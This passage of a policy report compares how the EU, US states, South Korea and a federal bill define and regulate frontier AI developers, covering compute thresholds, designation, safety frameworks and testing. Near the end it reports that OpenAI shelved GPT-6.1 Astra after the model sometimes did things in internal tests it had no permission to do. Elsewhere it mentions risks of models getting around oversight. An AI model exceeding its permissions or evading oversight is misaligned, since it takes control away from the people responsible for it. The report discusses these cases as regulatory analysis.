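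Near a threshold, a small change in training can determine whether a company is covered. If the third company had trained on 16 trillion tokens, its model would probably have been only slightly weaker. But its total would have been 9.6 × 10^25, which would have put it outside both American schemes too, unless later training made up the difference.

### How well compute identifies dangerous models

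Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given level of capability takes fewer operations each year, and a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP today can do things that once took much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds shortsighted. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Companies with large computing resources, which the thresholds are likely to cover anyway, should therefore find many of these methods first. But once they publish a method, smaller companies can use it.

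Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and usually does better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Coding ability matters because it also helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models exceeded 10^26 operations.

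*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how large the effect could be. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute on each answer. If this is even roughly right for some tasks, a model below the EU's presumption threshold could match one above the American threshold on those tasks.

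One possible repair is to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, in effect

score = a log(training compute) + b log(compute at use)

where a and b are weights. A developer could then no longer avoid the threshold simply by moving work from training to use. But the paper itself calls the measure imperfect, and a law based on it would have to say how much use to assume. A customer can run the same model for a second or for a day, and can decide this long after release.

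Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models. The EU's rule adds the original model's compute to the distilled model's, but a company that trains its model on a competitor's answers may not know how much compute the competitor used. In the United States, a company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer, but several duties apply only to its frontier models. California's large developers, for instance, must write safety frameworks for their frontier models, so a small distilled model can fall outside the framework even when the law covers its developer.

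A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the growth of total AI compute, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
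|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast may be too low because its database includes only notable models, or too high because some of the models will never be on sale in the EU or the United States. It also counts models, not companies, and one company may release many. Even so, a category that legislators designed for a handful of exceptional models could contain well over a hundred, and regulators with few technical staff would have to divide their attention among them.

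Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast under this threshold is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep the workload manageable. But older models would be released from regulation as training runs grew, even if they were still dangerous, and developers could not know in advance when a competitor's larger run would change their status.

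The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training, because they have to plan and pay for their chips in advance. A capability test requires a trained model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments can therefore ask for a risk assessment before a run starts. Only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and companies below the threshold avoid the regulatory burden. California's definition makes use of early compute estimates by including developers that have begun training and intend to pass 10^26 operations.

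*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and concludes that governments should use it to select models for closer examination, not to decide which activities may go ahead. The laws largely do this, since crossing a threshold brings duties to assess and report but does not in itself prohibit a model. Ansari similarly regards thresholds as necessary but insufficient.

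This defence works better for the EU than for the United States. If a first filter selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, the model may go unexamined unless the law has another way to reach it. The EU Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, while California's law and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent.

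### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than 1 billion dollars on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of how much compute any single model used. The third invented developer would qualify if it spent more than 1 billion of its 3 billion dollars last year.

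Their argument begins with dangers that a law about individual models can miss, because they are not properties of any one model. A foreign government may steal a new training method that a company failed to protect, and use it to build its own models. An employee may sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company may combine dozens of small models, none of which passes the threshold, into a system more powerful than its largest model.

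The proposal also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous behaviour it had found, wherever it had found it. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so requiring a report on every adjustment would be unworkable, and requiring reports only on major releases would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the proposal with American financial regulation, much of which applies to firms because their products change quickly. Drug regulation works product by product, partly because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

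The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that such a split would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates.

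A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading firms would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer beyond investment in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. This leaves a large gap, because better algorithms and distillation weaken a spending threshold much as they weaken a compute threshold. A company that needs fewer operations also needs less money.

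The sample wording covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can reason about as well as a typical human, so a company could dispute which of its projects have that aim. Planned spending is also hard to verify. Still, an ordinary official would find these questions easier than deciding how to count a failed training run, because companies already keep accounts that auditors check.

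California's law and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches. A company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, and how heavy its duties are then depends on its finances. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such combinations could be a sensible intermediate step, though they keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. For example, a company could spend 20 billion dollars on many smaller models and not be covered by either scheme.

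### The EU's review of its threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical developments make this necessary. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure.

Pressure to use this power began before the duties applied. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

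LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That ordering is awkward because the less the Commission can learn about a model from its compute, the more it needs clear criteria for designating models in other ways.

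Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the European Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Commission describes it as "currently under review".

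Whether to raise the threshold depends on what the category is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer close to them, which supports raising it. If the purpose is to find models that could help with a biological weapon, the progress of competitors is irrelevant, and better algorithms support a lower threshold or more use of designation. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for the second hypothetical developer. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, compared with 165 for the current one.

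## How a developer enters and leaves the category

A threshold has little effect until someone determines that a company has passed it. In California, the company must determine this itself, and its duties apply as soon as it fits the definition. The EU requires the provider to notify the Commission, but lets the provider argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the Japanese draft of 2024 would have let the government designate developers. New York, China and the pending FRONTIER Act also rely on registration or filing.

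### Automatic status

No agency decides who is a frontier developer in California. Under the definition given by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an unfinished training run counts if the company intends it to pass the threshold, so a company enters the category on the first day of a sufficiently large run. It becomes a large frontier developer after a calendar year with enough revenue, and loses that status after a year with too little. The basic status is permanent, so a company that trained one frontier model and then stopped developing AI would remain a frontier developer. It would have little to do, though, because most of the duties concern new models and incidents.

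This arrangement needs no staff, and a dispute over an official decision cannot delay the duties. But the state may not know which companies the law covers, because outsiders usually cannot see how much compute a developer used. A company that miscounts its compute or doesn't report it could escape notice until something goes wrong.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions would also apply automatically. They cover a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but, unlike California's, do not mention the compute that the company intends to use. A developer partway through a run could therefore argue that its model is not a frontier model because it has not yet passed 10^26 operations.

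### Registration and filing

The government can identify large frontier developers by requiring them to register. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website would bar these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary for AI Security. The duty would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever came later.

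The statement would give the company's names, its offices in the United States and three contact points. A privately held company would also have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50 percent. The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transferred a frontier model to a new owner, and would pay a fee to cover the cost of the system. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

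The registration clause does not let the Under Secretary reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so it is not a licence. It also depends on companies' honesty, because the published list would not show that a company met the definition but broke the law by never filing.

New York's act has a similar requirement for large frontier developers, which file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. China's filing requirement depends on the service a company offers, not on its compute or revenue. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Even a small company with a modest chatbot may have to file. A company that trains a model for its own use does not have to, however large the model is.

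### Notification in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider of a model that meets the condition for systemic risk to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the provider learning that it will.

A provider usually knows before training starts whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below, they must keep monitoring the total, since later training may push it over. For now, apart from certain modified models, only the compute threshold triggers the duty to notify, so a provider whose model matched the best in the world after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would not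 have to notify the Commission.

Monitoring continues after release because the Commission treats everything a provider builds from one pretraining run as a single model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning before release. A year later it spends another 1 × 10^24 on an improved version and sells it under a new name. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission.

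The same rule can also postpone duties. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts in its published answers to companies that this grace period may cover a new release if it is based on an older pretraining run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release is covered, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

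In its notification, the provider must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It needs to submit evidence about capabilities only if it wants to contest the classification.

To rebut the presumption of systemic risk, a provider must show that its model, exceptionally, presents none. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, with forecasts based on scaling laws. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 1.2 × 10^26.

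A provider cannot escape the category by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that refuses dangerous requests still presents the risk those refusals are meant to reduce. This is sensible, since someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the refusals. The guidelines allow that a highly capable model might present no systemic risk for some other reason, but they give no example.

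The special duties apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for it to answer. Even a company with a good case may therefore have to carry out the full risk assessment. Before refusing, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the special duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

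### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model that no presumption covers, in which case the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. According to the Commission's answers to companies, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents.

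The Commission can act on its own initiative or after its scientific panel issues a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members with two-year terms and that its work includes classifying models.

A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, for instance that most business users have moved to other models. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start cannot use this procedure and would have to go to the EU courts.

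The right to reassessment does not cover models that entered the upper tier by passing the compute threshold. This gap is strange because those models are the most likely to fall behind as competitors improve. The Commission partly fills it in its answers to companies, where it states that it may consider information that arrives after the notification and that its decision may set conditions for a later reassessment.

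Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published the list or announced any designation or rejected argument under Article 52. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has begun to use its other powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained powers of enforcement.

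The Commission has designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* says the service had reported more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the act's threshold. The designation applies to ChatGPT as an online service and does not classify its underlying models under the AI Act.

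### Companies that modify another company's model

Under the EU's one-third rule, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, this substitute is less than a third of the normal limit of 1.2 × 10^25. A company planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute the original used.

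The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed limit would cover a minor change to a very large model and miss a thorough retraining of a small one. But a relative limit still misses modifications that add a dangerous capability using little compute.

The guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and they call the one-third figure "indicative". A company that used very little compute to teach a model to design pathogens could therefore arguably become a provider without reaching that figure. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would settle the question.

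A company that passes the limit has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, since the original provider could not have foreseen them. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier.

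The FRONTIER Act has no one-third rule. Its compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that downloads and fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might count as the developer of a frontier model, even though another company did nearly all the training. A court could avoid this result by reading "the developer" as the company that carried out the original run. The bill would be clearer if it defined the term this way.

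### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights for free can still fall under EU law, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider. If the licence is free and open-source and the model has no systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

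Many models that people call open fail the licence test. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It fails if it bans commercial use or requires businesses with more than a certain number of users to buy a separate licence. It may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

The exemption ends when a model enters the upper tier. This is the right place to end it, because openness makes a model easier to study but impossible to recall. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing an existing model's weights could count as a "substantial modification" if the release made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report.

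### Affiliates, foreign developers and internal models

California's law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and the FRONTIER Act would count their AI spending too. But the bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers companies that control each other, or are under common control, only if that control runs through an intermediary. A subsidiary that the parent owns directly might therefore not count, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

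The EU has no revenue test, so the issue is which company in a group is the provider. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A parent company that sells a model trained by its subsidiary is therefore the provider.

Providers are covered wherever they are located. A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly requires some large foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent.

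The provider is harder to identify when a model reaches the EU inside another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The American developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the Canadian company becomes the provider. A developer can therefore use a contract term to pass its duties to a company that may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

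EU law is weak on models that a company uses only internally, because its duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission treats internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants would qualify. A model that only helps its developer's researchers design the next model probably would not, although one could argue that this work is essential to the developer's later products. In California, a company's status depends on training, so an unreleased model counts from the start of training.

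### Who can change the thresholds

The EU gives the most discretion to officials. The Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can also use such acts to add benchmarks and other indicators under Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, and to rewrite the criteria for designation in Annex XIII under Article 52. Some of the preparatory work already exists. The European Commission (2025) describes six reports from outside experts, including one on compute thresholds and one on how to categorise general-purpose models. The one-third rule for modifiers is easier to change because it appears only in guidelines that the Commission can revise itself.

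An earlier version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed this power and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes each year, which only the legislature can adopt. This keeps an important choice with elected legislators, but a threshold could stay out of date for years if they are busy or divided.

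Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. However, the Under Secretary could only raise thresholds, and so could not follow that instruction if a model below them became dangerous. A raised threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would not cancel duties that had already arisen.

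### Predictability and the dangerous small developer

With a fixed threshold, a company knows before it spends anything on training whether it will fall into the category. A start-up can plan a training run below the threshold, and investors can estimate the cost of crossing it. A fixed threshold also protects companies from an official who wants to burden one of them for political reasons. Designation weakens this protection. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation without weighting them, so the maker of a specialised biology model can't calculate whether it will be designated.

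Better training methods may let small developers build dangerous models, so a law needs a way to cover them. The EU procedure limits the resulting uncertainty for developers fairly well, because a company has no special duties until it learns that it has been designated, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Officials can use a power to designate only if they can find the model. The EU's lower tier helps because the AI Office can ask the provider of any general-purpose model for its technical documentation, including test results. Open-source providers below the upper tier are exempt from providing this, but officials can download their models and test them directly. Developers are most likely to escape designation if they keep a small model private or modify an existing one with little compute. The scientific panel may also know little about these models.

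American legislators have put more weight on predictability. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company below the compute threshold could be sure that no official would bring it into the category, however dangerous its model turned out to be. A narrow power to designate such a model would reduce that certainty only slightly if officials had to give written reasons and the company had a right to be heard.

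## Safety verification inside the company

A company in one of these categories has to examine its own models before any outsider does. Legislators can require this in two ways. They can make the developer write and publish its own safety rules and make it illegal for the developer to break them. They can also set a standard that the developer must meet regardless of its own rules. The American state laws rely almost entirely on companies' own rules. The EU lets companies write many of the rules but also expects the remaining risk to be acceptable.

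### One model under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations in other countries. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

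Suppose the second developer from the earlier comparison, whose model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, has signed the Code. The following steps come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The company first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess severe risks and decide when safeguards suffice. The framework must define levels of risk, called tiers, and describe the safeguards needed at each one. It must also estimate when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any it has built, which gives staff time to prepare. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

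During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each time the compute used doubles. A surprising result can lead to a full assessment, which the Code requires before release in any case.

The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a small group with basic laboratory training uses the model to obtain and grow a dangerous virus.

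The company then investigates how likely the scenario is. Some evidence, such as interviews with virologists and records of past attacks, does not depend on the model. The rest comes from model evaluations. Testers can give the model sets of questions or try to trick it into providing forbidden instructions. They can also run a human uplift study, in which some volunteers plan a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and others use only internet searches. If 30 percent of the volunteers with the model succeed and 20 percent of those without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The Code also requires open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions won't reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

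Next, the company compares the result with the criteria in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Suppose the dangerous tier begins at an uplift of 15 points and the company measured 10. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. With a margin of 5 points, the company would have to treat the model as having reached the tier.

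The company would then add safeguards. It could remove papers on pathogens from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, or give only vetted customers access at first. These safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them with deceptive prompts or further training. The company must also protect the model's weights against various attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to 1 million euros to spend. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

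Once the safeguards are in place, the company repeats the assessment. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold the model, restrict access or withdraw a model already on sale, as the case requires.

After release, the company keeps looking for evidence that the assessment was wrong. It can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, and search online forums for signs of misuse. If it connects the model to a tool that controls laboratory equipment, or learns of a near miss involving a similar model, it may have to assess the risks again. It must normally reassess its most capable models at least every six months. It must also review the framework every year to check whether the rules are still adequate and whether staff have followed them. The company can skip parts of the process for a model that scores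 no higher than one already assessed and presents no new danger.

### How much the Code leaves to the company

The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The company in the example chose the 15-point threshold itself, and a competitor could choose 25. Each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office and use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company that ran only old and easy tests would clearly fall short. But the Code does not determine which company is right if both use the latest methods and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

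METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blank sections for a company to fill in. The template saves companies work, but a company could fill in every section without having thought hard about the most difficult question, which is where its thresholds should be.

The process is also expensive for companies well behind the leaders. The experts who led the drafting write that they assumed only five to fifteen providers would have to follow it. They urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks at the frontier of capabilities. Unless the Commission does so or raises the compute threshold, the AI Office will have to hold many other companies to a procedure meant for a few leading ones.

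### California's framework

California's law covers much of the same ground but demands less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
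- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased weights;
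- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, although it must still publish a transparency report with each new model.

The law requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds, but does not specify what they should be. A company could choose a threshold that no model will reach for years and still have a framework with all ten parts. An earlier draft, which appears in the bill's entry on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website, would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but legislators dropped that phrase.

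The duty to comply still makes a framework's promises legally binding. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with certain cyber skills until red-teamers have failed to defeat the model's safeguards. If the company releases the model early, it breaks state law. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Unfortunately, the duty will also lead cautious lawyers to prefer vague frameworks, because precise promises are easier to break.

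The company can also change the commitments in its framework, which it must review every year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification. As the law is worded, a company could even drop a rule, release a model that the rule would have stopped, and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might hold the company to the version still on its website at the time of release, but the law does not settle this.

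California's legislators declared in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks. The amended New York act, as published by the State Senate, contains almost the same sentence. In both acts the sentence is a statement of intent, and the framework provisions do not require developers to keep risk below any particular level.

### New York, Illinois, South Korea and the federal bill

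New York's framework duty closely resembles California's. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, both states require large developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York can tighten the requirement more easily, however. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services power to make rules on incident reporting, so changing the framework requirements would normally take a new statute.

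A version of the Illinois bill from before final passage uses nearly the same words as California's law, including the duty to comply. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), confirms that the framework must also cover internal use. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach with federal securities law, which requires a company that sells shares to disclose its business risks but does not have officials decide whether the business is a good one. Similarly, Illinois can require a developer to describe its safety rules and hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows them, without judging the models.

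Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies responsible for AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT specifies how companies must carry out these duties, and the Act does not depend on a published framework. Officials can therefore make the requirements stricter without waiting for companies to revise their own rules. The Act itself does not set a maximum level of risk.

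The FRONTIER Act would start from a framework much like California's and add federal requirements. Under the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, leaving them about six months to adapt if the Under Secretary met the deadline.

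These regulations could remove much of the vagueness, for instance by requiring a framework to state its thresholds in measurable terms and name the result that would stop a release. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could set the threshold itself, because the power is to set requirements for frameworks, which the bill describes mainly as accounts of how a developer does things. The bill's list of what a framework must contain also omits California's separate item on applying safeguards, although it later refers to "such mitigation". This looks like a drafting error that the regulations could correct.

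For very large frontier developers, the bill comes closer to setting a standard for the outcome. A licensed outside body would assess whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives a year. If the same model speeds up medical research that saves 1,000 lives a year, it would pass because its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, even though many people would refuse the gamble. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, and the company has an incentive to estimate the benefits generously. The EU Code's test of acceptability does not mention benefits.

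The table shows how far each law relies on the company's own rules.

| Law | The company's own rules | Standard set by the state |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories write a framework and choose their own tiers | Risks must be acceptable; the Code prescribes the steps and state-of-the-art methods |
| California SB 53 | Large developers write, publish and follow a framework | Ten required topics, but no required level of safety |
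| New York RAISE Act | Similar duty to California's | Required topics; a state office can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duty, from 2028 | Required topics, but no required level of safety |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No published framework required | Duty to assess and reduce risks; the ministry specifies how |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large developers write, publish and follow a framework | Minimum requirements by regulation; a risk-benefit test for very large developers |

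### Three company decisions in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of rules, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version drops that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

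The exception has a serious argument behind it, because if a careful company stops while a less careful one continues, the dangerous model still appears and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. But a company is most tempted to cut its testing short in a close race, so the exception removes the pledge when the public most needs it. A developer that sets its own rules can lawfully make this change, though if the rule is in its California framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification. A signatory of the EU Code has less freedom, because it has committed not to proceed while the risks are unacceptable, and the Code makes no exception for companies without a lead.

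OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra makes a better case for self-set rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version, which began to reach customers two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had defined the Critical level beforehand, and when its own model reached that level, it restricted a feature it could have sold.

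Still, OpenAI itself decided where the Critical level begins, whether Astra had reached it, and which safeguards were enough for release. A different company could have rated the same model one level lower. Restricting access makes misuse by customers harder, but it does nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

Later that month OpenAI went further with its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it had no permission to do.

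None of the American state laws sets a level of reliability that would have forced this decision. A rule in OpenAI's own framework might have, but the company may also have worried about lawsuits or its reputation. A poorer company, or one whose competitor was about to release a similar model, might have released the model despite the same results. The company's own staff might also go on using a model after its public release is shelved. A model that exceeds its permissions can do damage on an internal network too, which is a good reason for California's requirement that frameworks cover internal use.

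### Why test results can mislead

All these rules and decisions rest on tests that can miss a dangerous ability. A tester who asks a question once and gets a poor answer may conclude that the model can't do the task, but a determined user would rephrase the question, give the model more time, connect it to other software or fine-tune it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out everything a model can do.

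The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test result. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. A company that reports only single attempts may put the model in too low a tier, since an attacker can usually try again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with the Code, reports some use of better methods, including flexible limits on how long the model can work in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons-related tests.

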